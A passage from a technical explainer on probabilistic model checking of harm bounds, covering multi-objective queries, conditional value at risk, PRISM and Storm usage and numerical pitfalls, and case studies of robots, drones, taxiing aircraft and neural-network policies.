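This returns the highest expected number of jobs in three steps among policies with a harm probability of at most 0.001. Unlike an ordinary P formula, a multi-objective query checks whether a suitable policy exists, so the result helps in designing an agent but does not certify one that nobody has inspected.

With one job per careful step and ten per fast step, three plans stand out. All of them use recovery in Degraded:

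| Maintenance in steps 1, 2 and 3 | Expected jobs | Harm within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|
| careful, careful, fast | 11.9 | 0.00041 |
| careful, fast, fast | 20.4 | 0.00121 |
| fast, fast, fast | 29.0 | 0.00203 |

Only the first plan meets the bound, but the agent can also choose a plan at random before it starts. If it picks the second plan with probability 0.74 and the first otherwise, the overall probability of harm is 0.001 and the expected number of jobs is 18.2, which is the best possible result. A regulator may not accept this, because in about three cases out of four the agent follows a plan already known to exceed the limit. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) studies trade-offs for policies with no randomness and limited memory, which are easier to implement. For the cluster, the best policy without randomness that meets the bound completes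 only 11.9 jobs on average.

All three plans end with a fast step. Any damage from that step can occur only after the horizon, so the step adds jobs without adding risk that the formula counts. An optimizer will exploit this whenever the horizon for harm ends when the work does. Extending the horizon for harm by a few steps, or limiting the probability that the cluster is in Degraded at the end, would remove much of the incentive.

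If neither objective has a bound, PRISM computes the trade-off (Pareto) curve, which contains the combinations where no policy can improve one objective without worsening the other. In the cluster, straight lines connect the three plans, because choosing randomly between two neighbouring plans can achieve any combination on the line between them. Beyond the third plan the curve is almost flat. Pressing on if the cluster degrades at the first step adds 0.025 jobs and raises the probability of harm from 0.00203 to 0.00345.

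*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) shows how to approximate such curves by linear programming for objectives without a time limit. In *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker observe that objectives with a time limit are very difficult to handle with linear programming, and approximate the curve gradually instead. The usual method combines the objectives into a single score. If the score is the number of jobs minus 10,500 times the probability of harm, the recursion over steps finds the second plan. Other weights give the other plans. Each result also rules out every combination with a better score, so the program can keep choosing new weights until the gap between the combinations it has achieved and those it has ruled out is small enough.

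When a query covers several harms, a policy may need memory to track which of them have occurred. According to *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (2014), a policy that must reach several targets with probability 1 may need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the query. Memoryless policies are enough if there is no time limit and the system never leaves a target after entering it.

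### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average cost in the worst fraction α of outcomes. For a total cost C, it equals

CVaR(α) = the minimum over z of [ z + E(max(C − z, 0)) / α ]

where E(max(C − z, 0)) is the expected amount by which the cost exceeds z. For policies A and B, the results are:

| Worst fraction α | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
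| 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.00001 | 1 | 1,000 |

At α = 0.001, a limit of 5 allows A and rules out B, while the probability bound of 0.001 does the opposite. At α = 0.01, the measure does not distinguish the policies, because the worst 1% of outcomes contains all the harm from either policy. The choice of α is therefore as important as the choice of p. A very small α makes the result depend on the rarest events in the model, whose probabilities are usually the least certain.

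If the policy is fixed, a program can use the budget recursion to compute the probability of every possible total cost, then average over the worst outcomes. To find the policy with the lowest conditional value at risk, it can fix z, minimize the expected excess over z, and repeat for other values of z. The policy has to track the cost so far, because the same action may be acceptable early but push the total above z later.

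### Which question each form answers

The table applies each form to the server cluster, starting in Normal, with a damage of 1,000 for permanent data loss and none for slow service. The trade-off covers every policy, and the other results are for the standard policy.

| Question | Form | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the probability of harm within 100 steps at most 0.01? | probability bound | no, it is 0.0211 |
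| How much damage occurs in 100 steps on average? | expected cumulative cost | 21.1 |
| How likely is harm before ten jobs are done? | reward-bounded reachability | 0.0022 |
| How long does the probability of harm stay within 0.01? | quantile | 47 steps |
| How many jobs can an agent expect to do in three steps with a harm probability of at most 0.001? | multi-objective query | 18.2 |
| How much damage occurs on average in the worst 5% of 100-step runs? | conditional value at risk | 421 |

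## How PRISM and Storm compute the answer

A three-state model is small enough to work through by hand, but a model of a real system may have millions of states. PRISM and Storm are widely used programs that run the same recursions at that scale.

### A model file, a query and a result

In PRISM's modelling language, the server cluster looks like this:

```
mdp

module cluster
  s : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 Normal, 1 Degraded, 2 Harm

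  [careful]  s=0 -> 0.99:(s'=0) + 0.01:(s'=1);
  [fast]     s=0 -> 0.95:(s'=0) + 0.05:(s'=1);
  [recover]  s=1 -> 0.90:(s'=0) + 0.08:(s'=1) + 0.02:(s'=2);
  [press_on] s=1 -> 0.95:(s'=0) + 0.05:(s'=2);
  [none]     s=2 -> true;
endmodule

label "harm" = s=2;
```

Each command starts with the name of an action. The condition before the arrow determines when the action is available, and the part after the arrow lists the possible next values of s with their probabilities. Two commands with the same condition give the agent a choice. The word "true" in the last command means nothing changes.

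A second file contains the query, with the horizon left open:

```
const int T;
Pmax=? [ F<=T "harm" ];
```

The user supplies the horizon when starting the program:

```
prism cluster.prism cluster.props -const T=3
```

PRISM builds a model with three states and ten transitions and returns 0.004875, the value of Pmax found earlier. If the modeller replaces "max=?" with a bound of 0.001, PRISM returns "false". To analyze the standard policy, the modeller deletes the commands for "fast" and "press_on", changes "mdp" to "dtmc" (discrete-time Markov chain) and asks for P=?, which gives 0.000414. The option `-const T=1:100` repeats the calculation for every horizon from 1 to 100.

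PRISM can also export the worst policy, which in this example is fast maintenance followed by pressing on. For a query with a horizon, the exported policy can include a memory value, because the worst action may depend on how many steps are left.

When it builds a model, PRISM checks that the probabilities in each command add up to 1, which catches many typing errors. A forgotten command is more dangerous, because if a state has no available command, PRISM keeps the system there forever and prints a warning. This is correct for Harm, so the last command could be left out. But if the modeller forgot both commands for Degraded, the cluster would stay there forever and the probability of harm would be 0 at every horizon. The `-nofixdl` switch turns the warning into an error.

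### The two programs

Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker report that PRISM was developed at the University of Birmingham and that by 2005 it had been used to analyze over 30 real-world protocols. It has graphical and command-line interfaces. Besides Markov chains and MDPs, it accepts continuous-time Markov chains, probabilistic timed automata, POMDPs and interval MDPs.

Storm is about ten years old and open source, and its developers include researchers in Aachen, Nijmegen and Eindhoven. It reads PRISM's language, so the file above works in both programs. It also reads JANI, a format for exchanging models between tools, and has Python libraries that let a researcher build a model, check it and reuse the result in a larger program. Volk and colleagues use these libraries to extract the best policy for a board game, then check that policy against a different goal.

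Volk and colleagues, who work on Storm, write that it has long excelled in performance. They cite the report of a 2020 tool competition, which developers of both programs helped write. Speed also depends on the model and the settings, since both programs offer several ways to store a model and several algorithms. Because the programs are separate, running both is a good way to check a result for a harm threshold. If they give different answers for the same file, at least one has a bug or a setting that needs attention.

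### When to stop

A query with a horizon of T steps needs exactly T rounds of the recursion, so the stopping point is fixed in advance. PRISM reports such a result as exact up to the precision of its arithmetic.

Without a horizon, the recursion has no fixed last round. Bianco and de Alfaro proposed solving the problem by linear programming, but PRISM normally uses value iteration, which repeats the recursion until, by default, no value changes by more than one part in a million between rounds. The values may still be far from the correct answer when it stops.

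Suppose that at each step a machine comes to harm with probability 0.0000004, retires safely with probability 0.0000006 and otherwise keeps running. The probability that it eventually comes to harm is 0.4. Value iteration starts at 0, and its first round gives 0.0000004. If the program stops when the absolute change is below one in a million, it stops here and reports a probability a million times too low. With the same threshold for relative change, it would stop at about 0.2, after some 693,000 rounds, although PRISM would first reach its default limit of 10,000 rounds and report an error. Both results are too low, so a system could appear to meet a limit on harm that it actually exceeds.

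Interval iteration fixes this by running the recursion twice, once starting from 0 and once starting from 1. The true value always lies between the two results, and the program stops when they are close enough. For the machine above, this takes about 14 million rounds. Checking a harm bound may take fewer, because the bound is known to hold as soon as the upper result is below p. For a bound of 0.5, the check takes about 1.8 million rounds.

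In an MDP, the upper sequence can get stuck. If a policy can circulate forever among a group of harmless states, each state in the group can keep the value 1 because the others have it. Merging the group into a single state before starting prevents this.

Storm also offers optimistic value iteration, which runs the recursion from below, guesses slightly higher values and applies the recursion to them once more. If no value rises, the guess is a valid upper bound. Volk and colleagues compared three methods on their board game, which has 22,469 states. Ordinary value iteration took 0.015 seconds, optimistic value iteration took 0.018 seconds, and policy iteration, which improves one policy at a time, took 0.24 seconds. The results differed by less than 0.000001. On this model, the extra assurance therefore added very little time. When they loosened the required precision from 0.000001 to 0.1,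 the answer fell from 0.6314 to 0.5815.

Ordinary value iteration is still PRISM's default for MDPs, so users who want guaranteed error bounds must turn on interval iteration themselves.

Clock-time horizons still involve some approximation. When checking a continuous-time chain, PRISM stops early if the probabilities appear to have converged, unless the user switches this off. It also offers a faster method for large chains that, by default, discards states with a probability below 10⁻¹² and ignores further steps once the probability that they matter is below one in a million. That second tolerance is too coarse for a harm bound of one in a million.

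### Rounding, exact arithmetic and certificates

Both programs normally use floating-point numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. The recursion for harm only adds and multiplies non-negative numbers, so rounding errors grow slowly. For a model as small as the cluster, the result should be accurate to within one part in a billion after a million rounds, even if the probability is tiny.

Subtraction is riskier because neighbouring floating-point numbers near 1 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart. If the probability of harm is 10⁻¹⁵ and the engineer computes it as 1 minus the probability of no harm, the result can be wrong by several percent. A probability of 10⁻¹⁷ comes out as 0. The two ways of writing a harm threshold are logically equivalent, but for very small p it's safer to compute the probability of harm directly.

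Rounding can also change the answer when the probability is equal or almost equal to the bound. The standard policy's probability of harm within three steps is exactly 0.000414, so a bound of 0.000414 holds, but a rounding error in the last digit could make the program report that the bound fails.

Exact arithmetic avoids the problem by working with fractions. PRISM has an exact mode, but it is limited to relatively small models and does not support queries with a horizon. A modeller can work around this by adding a step counter to the state and stopping the system when the counter reaches T. "Harm within T steps" then becomes "harm ever" in a larger model. For the cluster with T = 3, the exact maximum is 39/8000. The amount of computation grows quickly with the horizon, because the larger model has a copy of the original states for each step and the fractions get longer. After 1,000 steps,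 their denominators can have about 2,000 digits.

It is also possible to compute approximately and check the result exactly. One extension of PRISM takes an approximate solution, looks for a simple fraction nearby and tests whether it is the exact answer. For an upper bound on harm, an exact answer isn't even necessary. A table of numbers that are slightly too high is enough:

| Steps left | Normal | Degraded |
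|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.0049 | not needed |

The table is a certificate that Pmax is at most 0.0049. To check it, we confirm for each entry and available action that the entry is at least the average of the entries one row up under that action, counting Harm as 1. For Normal with three steps left, careful maintenance gives 0.002975 and fast maintenance gives 0.004875, both below 0.0049. A short program can do this check with exact fractions, without relying on the program that produced the table. The linear program that Volk and colleagues use for queries without a horizon also has one inequality for each state and action, so any values that satisfy them all are a certificate too.

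The worst policy gives evidence in the other direction, because Pmax is at least as high as that policy's harm probability. PRISM has a test mode that checks exported policies this way. Neither check detects errors in the model file, such as a wrong probability.

### Too many states

If each machine in a system can be normal, degraded or harmed, a system of n machines has 3ⁿ possible states. Ten machines have 59,049 states and twenty have about 3.5 billion. PRISM's default method needs two to four 8-byte numbers for every state, and according to PRISM's documentation, a typical PC can handle between 10 million and 100 million states. Sixteen machines, with 43 million states, are within that range, but seventeen, with 129 million, exceed it.

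Symbolic storage reduces the memory needed for the transition table. A decision diagram represents the table as a series of tests on the state's variables and stores each repeated part only once. In Volk and colleagues' board game example, a diagram with 946 nodes replaces a table of 44,954 transitions. Symbolic storage works best for regular models with few distinct probabilities.

The results are harder to compress, because after a few rounds nearly every state may have a different probability of harm. PRISM's default "hybrid" method therefore stores the transitions in a diagram and the results in an ordinary array. Its "MTBDD" method uses diagrams for both and can handle far larger models, but its performance is unpredictable. The "sparse" and "explicit" methods use ordinary tables that leave out the zeros. The sparse method is usually faster than the hybrid one but can handle only about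 a tenth as many states.

Another approach is to reduce the number of states. Merging states that behave alike removes 95% of the states in the board game. Abstraction also merges states that behave differently. The program treats the difference as an additional choice, so the maximum harm probability in the smaller model is at least as high as in the original. If that maximum is within the bound, the original system also meets the bound. If not, the program can split some of the merged states and repeat the check. One of PRISM's methods for timed automata works this way, and similar abstractions help with neural-network policies.

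Partial exploration leaves some states unexamined. The program calculates an upper limit on the probability of harm by counting all of these states as harm, and a lower limit by counting them all as safe. Suppose it doesn't explore beyond Degraded in the server cluster under the standard policy. The probability of reaching Degraded within three steps is 1 − 0.99³, about 0.0297, so the probability of harm is between 0 and 0.0297. This is enough to confirm a bound of 0.05 but not one of 0.001. The method works well when the system is unlikely to reach most of its states within the horizon.

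### Simulating runs

Statistical model checking counts how many simulated runs end in harm. It doesn't require building the whole model, and the number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of states.

Suppose that N independent runs all end without harm. If the true probability of harm per run were p or more, the chance of this result would be at most (1 − p)ᴺ. To support the bound p with 95% confidence, N must be large enough to make that chance at most 0.05:

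(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ 0.05

N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For p = 0.000001, this gives 2,995,731 runs. If one run ends in harm, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million.

A computer can simulate 3 million runs of a simple model fairly quickly. But if each run of the real system takes an hour, 3 million runs take about 340 years, or about four months with a thousand copies running in parallel.

A system can also satisfy the bound and fail the test. For a bound of 0.001, the formula requires 2,995 harm-free runs. Under the standard policy, the cluster's probability of harm within three steps is 0.000414, but the cluster has a 29% chance of completing all of those runs without harm. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system needs a harm probability almost 60 times lower than the bound.

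PRISM's general-purpose methods can need far more runs. One of them guarantees that the estimate is within ε of the true probability, except with probability δ, by using

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. With ε = 0.000001 and δ = 0.05, that is about 1.8 trillion. The formula has to work for every possible probability, including those near one half, where the results vary most. Another method calculates a confidence interval from the variation between runs, but if no run ends in harm there is no variation, and the formula gives an interval of zero width. For rare harms, the calculation for harm-free runs is more useful than either.

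Simulation suits a fixed policy. Each step has known probabilities, so the program can draw the next state at random, and even a complicated neural network only has to be run on the states that occur. An MDP without a fixed policy does not define a random run, because nothing determines which action to take. PRISM therefore picks among the available actions with equal probability and displays a warning. In the cluster, the probability of harm within three steps under this random policy is 0.00211, less than half of Pmax. With enough runs, simulation would therefore support a bound of 0.003, which the worst policy violates.

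Simulating more policies does not fully solve this. In the cluster example, there are 64 ways to assign an action to Normal and Degraded at each of three steps, and over 100 steps there are 2²⁰⁰. If a search finds a policy that violates the bound, that shows the bound does not hold for every policy. If it finds none, it may have missed the worst policy, whereas the recursion covers every policy.

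## Studies of robots, drones and road vehicles

The probabilities in the server cluster example are invented. For a real machine, researchers have to estimate them from tests, simulations or expert judgment, which is often harder than running the model checker. Since the late 2010s, they have tried this for underwater vehicles, drones, taxiing aircraft, warehouse vehicles and cars. Most of their formulas are very short, so the studies differ mainly in their models.

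### Failures too rare to observe

An underwater robot that works on pipelines can puncture one, but engineers will rarely, if ever, see this in their data. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, dealt with this problem for a vehicle that searches the seabed for a panel of valves and turns them. Their Markov chain has six states, including searching, low visibility in muddy water, mission complete and catastrophic failure. The query

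P=? [ true U (s=6) ]

returns the probability that the next mission ends in state 6, the catastrophic failure. It has no step bound, but each mission in the model ends in success or in some kind of failure, so the query covers one mission however long it lasts.

Zhao and colleagues use 50 simulated missions in their experiments, with parameters based on PANDORA, a research project on underwater robots, although they describe the data as coming from a real deployment. Counting occurrences is good enough for estimating the probability of common events. For example, the vehicle entered muddy water 301 times in 1,566 search steps at one of two speeds, which suggests a probability of about 0.19. There were no catastrophic failures, so counting would give an estimate of zero for their probability.

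They therefore start from an expert's confidence θ that a catastrophic failure in muddy water is impossible. If the vehicle has since made n moves from that state without a catastrophe, the estimated probability of one at the next such move is at most

(1 − θ)/θ × 1/(n + 1) × (n/(n + 1))ⁿ

whatever else the expert believed beforehand. With θ = 0.9 they obtained 0.000032, which corresponds to about 1,280 moves. PRISM then gave a probability of catastrophic failure in the next mission between 0.000796 and 0.00155, and a probability of success between 0.857 and 0.961.

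Because the missions were simulated, the true probability per move is known to be 0.00001. The estimate is about three times higher, so it is conservative, but it depends heavily on the expert's confidence. If θ were 0.5, the formula would give a value nine times as high, and the risk per mission would rise to about 1%. Without any expert, 1,280 moves free of catastrophe would support an upper bound of about 0.0023 with 95% confidence, which is about seventy times the estimate.

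The vehicle also repeats the check during the mission. To make this fast, PRISM first solves the chain with variables in place of the uncertain probabilities, and the vehicle then inserts its latest estimates into the resulting expression. If new data disagree with earlier missions, the range of possible answers widens, which can serve as a warning. For example, if the sensors fail to detect muddy water, the vehicle continues its normal search but finds neither valves nor mud, and several estimates drift from their expected values at once.

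### A mission limited by a battery

In *Towards Integrating Formal Verification of Autonomous Robots with Battery Prognostics*, Zhao, Osborne and colleagues (2019) modelled a drone that inspects 36 wind turbines from a base in the middle of a wind farm. Before each inspection, the drone predicts how much charge will be left afterwards and flies back to recharge if the prediction is below a reserve. Only the wind is random in the model. It can switch between low and high before each action, and high wind increases the power the drone needs.

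The layout and battery data come from an industry survey and published experiments, but Zhao and colleagues chose the wind probabilities as scenarios. The query P=? [ F (s=7) ] gives the probability of completing the mission, and the only possible failure is an empty battery. For a new battery of 11 ampere-hours, the results were:

| Reserve | Chance that the wind changes | States in the model | Probability of success | Expected time in minutes |
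|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1 | 108,688 | 1 | 4,700 |
| 25% | 0.1 | 117,765 | 0.91 | 3,886 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 108,688 | 1 | 7,483 |
| 25% | 0.3 | 117,765 | 0.89 | 5,622 |

In the first scenario, lowering the reserve to 25% raises the probability of an empty battery from 0 to 9% and shortens the average mission by about 17%. Part of that reduction comes from failed missions that ended early.

In the model, a larger battery makes the drone less safe at some capacities between 12 and 13 ampere-hours, because the drone attempts more work on each charge. In one failed mission, with a battery of 12.8 ampere-hours, the wind rose as the drone reached a far corner on its 23rd charge. The predicted charge was still above 30%, so the drone carried out the inspection and then had too little charge left to land. A reserve that never failed with the smaller battery can therefore fail with a slightly larger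 one. This drop in safety disappears in simpler models that ignore battery ageing and the faster drain at low charge, the two features that Zhao and colleagues wanted to test.

The model sets the probability of every failure other than running out of battery to zero, so the reported success probability of 1 means only that the battery never runs out in this model. Zhao and colleagues mention one in ten thousand as a realistic probability of a failed landing. The safest scenario has about 43 recharges, each after a landing, so at that rate landings alone would add a risk of roughly 0.4%.

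Later work has moved from checking a fixed plan to computing one that meets the limit. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe this as a clear trend and mention a planning system for underwater vehicles that collect data from sensor networks. *PRO-SPECT* (2026) computes such a plan for a drone that takes off from and lands on a mobile charging station. Travel times are random, and a failure occurs when the drone has to fly longer than its maximum flight time. The planner minimizes the mission's expected duration while keeping the probability of failure over all flights within a limit the user chooses.

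### Cameras that misjudge the position

A neural network that interprets camera images is much harder to model than a drone's battery, because its errors depend on light, weather and millions of parameters. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. From each image, TaxiNet estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right.

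In their model, Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of error rates. To build the table, they ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images whose true positions were known. Of 7,035 images in which the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network classified 4,748 correctly, 2,139 as pointing left and 148 as pointing right. An aircraft pointing straight ahead therefore appears to point left with probability 0.304 in the model. The resulting Markov chain has five distances from the centre line and three headings, and tracks the true and estimated positions separately.

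The query for leaving the taxiway is

P=? [ F (cte = −1) ]

where "cte" is the distance from the centre line and −1 marks any distance above eight metres. A second query covers turning by more than 35 degrees. Neither formula contains a horizon. Instead, the model has a counter that stops the aircraft when it reaches a chosen number N. This avoids a possible mistake, because each control cycle takes five steps of the chain, one each for checking the image, estimating the distance, estimating the heading, choosing an action and moving. A bound of 30 steps in the formula would have covered only six cycles.

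The published results are graphs, but small cases can be worked out from the published code. For N = 4, which allows three moves from the centre line, the probabilities are:

| | Off the taxiway | Turned too far |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.0091 | 0.0171 |
| Network with a check on each image | 0.0040 | 0.0076 |

The check rejects images that the network is likely to misclassify, and the system then takes another image. The check accepted about 82% of the test images and more than halved both risks. Over 99% of the calculated risk of leaving the taxiway in three moves is on the right-hand side. This is because the network often classifies a straight aircraft as pointing left, the controller corrects to the right, and the network may then fail to detect the new error.

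These results assume that the test images are independent samples of the conditions the aircraft will meet, and that these conditions do not change. The chain also draws a new error independently at each cycle, although glare or a dirty lens would affect many images in a row. The system stops after the image check rejects ten images in a row. The probability of this is about three in a hundred million if rejections are independent, but much higher if the lens is dirty.

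Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but the program could not finish the calculation beyond N = 4 within two hours. The intervals do not account for errors that never occurred in the data. The network never placed the aircraft on the right in the 398 images from the far left of the taxiway, so the model gives this error a probability of zero. By the rule for harm-free runs, 398 images can only support an upper bound of about 0.75% on its probability. The study included no taxiing trials, and the team left validation in hardware simulations to future work.

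A successor study puts the horizon and the bound into the formula. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, write the safety property as

P≤p [ F≤n unsafe ]

The study uses a finite horizon because, as in the server cluster, the probability of failure over unlimited time is often 1. It replaces the aircraft with a simulated TurtleBot4, a small wheeled robot, and uses 5,500 simulated images to train and test the network. The researchers computed P=? [ F≤n′ "fail" ] for every horizon n′ from 1 to 30, and each query took at most about 1.5 seconds.

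Scarbro and colleagues' robot has a shield that sometimes leaves it no permitted action. In the model, this outcome counts as "stuck" rather than as a failure. More cautious settings reduced the probability of failure, partly because the robot got stuck before it could fail. They therefore also report the probabilities of getting stuck and of completing all n′ steps. A harm threshold alone would have favoured the settings under which the robot rarely finishes.

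It also matters whether the label refers to the world or to what the agent believes about it. Archibald, Sevegnani and Xu (2025), in *Modelling and verifying BDI agents under uncertainty*, study belief-desire-intention agents, which choose plans from a library according to their current beliefs. One example is a robotic submarine that inspects a pipeline. Its MDP has 211 states, and the probabilities are illustrative. The query

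Pmax=? [ F (pipe_found ∧ thruster_functional ∧ report_sent) ]

gives the highest probability of success under any strategy. The best strategy is to look for the pipe from close to the seabed, then survey it and send the report from further up, where seaweed is less likely to block the thrusters. Each of the three actions has the desired effect with probability 0.9, so the probability of success is 0.9³, or 0.729.

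However, all three labels describe the submarine's beliefs. The model has no separate variable for whether the thrusters actually work, whereas the TaxiNet model applies its error label to the aircraft's true position. Belief-based labels may be sufficient for comparing strategies, but they would be a serious weakness in a harm threshold, because damage that the agent failed to notice would not count.

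### Situations missing from the tests

Proma, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*, describe a vehicle that patrols a warehouse. They define a situation by four yes-or-no conditions: whether the vehicle is passing through a door, and whether it encounters a fixed obstacle, a person or another vehicle. This gives 16 combinations. Their Markov chain contains 12 of them and a permanent failure state. They ran this query from each situation:

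`filter(state, P=? [ F<10 "fail" ], s=2)`

The filter selects the starting state, here situation 2. Since the bound is "less than 10", the horizon is nine steps. Some of the results are:

| Starting situation, away from doors | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle | 0.439 |
| A person | 0.370 |
| A person and another vehicle | 0.220 |
| None of these | 0.201 |
| An obstacle, a person and another vehicle | 0.112 |

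When nothing is nearby, the vehicle fails with probability 0.01 per step, so nine such steps would give a risk of only 8.6%. The computed risk is more than twice as high because the vehicle may meet a person or another vehicle on the way, which raises its probability of failure to 0.07 or more per step. Testing each situation separately would miss this effect, which is a good reason to use a Markov chain.

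The last row is surprising because the most crowded situation is the safest. The vehicle may behave more carefully there, or the estimate may be poor. Proma and colleagues do not discuss this result. They say the probabilities come from system tests but do not report how many tests they ran, so readers cannot judge how reliable any of the figures are.

They left out the other four situations, assuming that the tests never produced them. In all four, the vehicle passes through a door with an obstacle in its path. Their hazard analysis had identified doorways as critical and required the vehicle to slow down there. The model therefore assigns zero probability to some of the situations that most concerned the safety engineers. Proma and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss rare but dangerous situations. A more cautious model could count the untested situations as failures, as partial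 exploration does with unexplored states.

### Traffic rules with their own deadlines

Rules for road vehicles often contain a time limit. *ProbGuard* (2025), which presents a system for monitoring AI agents, includes a rule that a car must start within 100 time units after a traffic light turns green if the road is clear. In the notation of the paper, this is

G( (φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ φ₃) ⟹ F[0,100] φ₄ )

where the first three conditions describe the green light and the clear road, and φ₄ means that the car starts. To check the rule on a Markov chain, the monitor adds a counter to the state. The counter starts when the conditions are met, and if it runs out before the car has moved, the chain enters a permanent violation state. The rule has then become an ordinary harm label, and the monitor can compute the probability of never reaching it, either without a time limit or within a finite horizon.

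The 100 time units are part of the definition of harm and do not limit the period over which harm counts. Suppose a car waiting at a green light has a 0.05 probability of starting in each time unit. The probability that it misses the 100-unit deadline is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Over a journey with 50 such lights, the probability of at least one missed deadline is about 26%. A regulator would therefore have to specify the length of the journey as well as the deadline.

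The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) applies probabilistic model checking to a car that parks itself among pedestrians. The car's part of the MDP is a simplified version of a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the vehicle. The pedestrians' walking speeds follow normal distributions that differ between adults, older people and children. While the car is driving, a shield overrides any command whose estimated probability of avoiding a collision is below a threshold.

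### How the studies chose the horizon

| System | Horizon | Main source of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle | one mission | simulated missions and expert confidence |
| Wind-farm drone | one mission, with recharges | battery data and assumed wind |
| Taxiing aircraft | a chosen number of control cycles | labelled images |
| Simulated taxiing robot | 1 to 30 steps | simulated images and assumed steering errors |
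| Submarine | one mission | illustrative values |
| Warehouse vehicle | nine steps | system tests |

A mission is a natural horizon for an operator deciding whether to launch, but it is less suitable for comparisons because a mission can last an hour or several days. Risk also accumulates over repeated missions, as it does over the cluster's 47-hour periods. At the upper estimate of 0.00155 per mission, the underwater vehicle has a 7.5% risk of catastrophic failure over fifty missions.

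A fixed number of steps makes designs easier to compare, but the number needs a justification. Proma and colleagues do not justify their limit of ten steps or state how long a step lasts. Their results are still useful for ranking the situations, although the ranking could change with the horizon. The starting situation matters less as the number of steps grows, as in the server cluster. Computing results for a range of horizons, as both taxiing studies do, avoids relying on a single choice.

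### Where the bound came from

None of the six systems in the table was tested against a bound from a safety standard, so readers have to decide whether the resulting probabilities are acceptable. Proma and colleagues cite a safety integrity level from the standard IEC 61508, but only for the confidence with which the vehicle must keep its distance. They could not easily have used that level's hourly failure rate as p, because they do not state how long each step lasts.

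Limited data are another obstacle. Even an error that never appeared in TaxiNet's 11,108 test images could have a probability of almost 0.0003 per image. A test set of this size is hardly enough to verify a limit close to aviation's one in a billion per flight-hour.

Other studies set a bound of their own choosing. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) checks whether the probability that a rocket ends its flight in a good state, or with its engine disengaged, is at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.9. These round numbers illustrate the method, but a rocket that only just met the 0.9 bound could still fail one time in ten.

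Developers can also compare a new system with the one it replaces. ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, designed to succeed the widely used TCAS. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), its main safety measure is the probability of a near mid-air collision, which was 17% to 54% lower than with TCAS on large sets of aircraft encounters. The American standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018.

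The harm label here is unusually precise. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The study models a neural-network version of similar collision-avoidance logic as a Markov decision process with one-second steps. Comparing ACAS X with TCAS has a practical advantage, because errors in the encounter model affect both systems and may partly cancel out. The comparison does not show that either system is safe enough, and it cannot be made for a machine with no predecessor.

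### Partial risks and real runs

Each of these models covers only some of the ways the machine can fail. The drone model includes running out of power but not crashing on landing, and the model of the taxiing aircraft includes misjudging its position but not brake failure. The computed probability is therefore only part of the total risk. If a regulator allows a total risk of 1%, the engineers have to divide it among the causes of failure and check each against its own share. The sum of the separate probabilities is an upper bound on the total, even if the causes are related.

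Some models combine several causes. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a radiation-measuring robot, using a Markov chain that includes its battery, its route and its risk of entering a forbidden zone. The user sets that risk as a parameter, so the accuracy of the result depends on the value chosen. The developers check the robot's logic and timing with other tools, because errors there require a different kind of model.

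None of the six studies in the table compares its computed failure probability with the frequency of failures in real operation. That comparison would take too many runs for rare harms, but the models also make predictions that are much easier to test. For example, the wind-farm model predicts that one mission in the safest scenario takes about 43 recharges and 78 hours. A few real missions would show whether these figures are roughly right. If they were badly wrong, there would be little reason to trust the model's probability of an empty battery.

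Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a long-term project that used probabilistic model checking on mobile robots in offices and care homes. As the map of the building changed, the robots' control software repeatedly solved multi-objective queries on Markov decision processes. The results helped the robots choose what to do next, and each day's operation supplied new data for the model.

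## Neural-network policies and shields

In the TaxiNet study, the neural network only estimated the aircraft's position, and a simple rule turned the estimate into a steering command. Other networks choose the actions themselves, usually after reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and receives rewards. Penalizing harm during training discourages it but does not limit its probability. A bound on Pmax would cover any such network without inspection, but Pmax is often too high to be useful. The alternatives are to check the trained network's behavior or to restrict the actions it can take.

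### From regions of states to an abstract MDP

A network that balances a pendulum receives two real numbers, the angle and the speed. The pendulum has infinitely many possible starting positions, so a program cannot check them one at a time. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) presents an algorithm called MOSAIC that checks whole regions of starting positions at once.

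The model consists of the network, the laws of motion and a description of faults, which are the only source of chance. In the experiments, the fault is a "sticky" action, which the hardware executes twice with probability 0.2. The pendulum fails when it tilts too far to recover. A single starting position is easy to analyze because each step either has a fault or doesn't, so seven steps allow at most 128 sequences.

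MOSAIC covers all starting positions by dividing them into boxes, each with a range of angles and speeds. Each box becomes a state of an abstract MDP.

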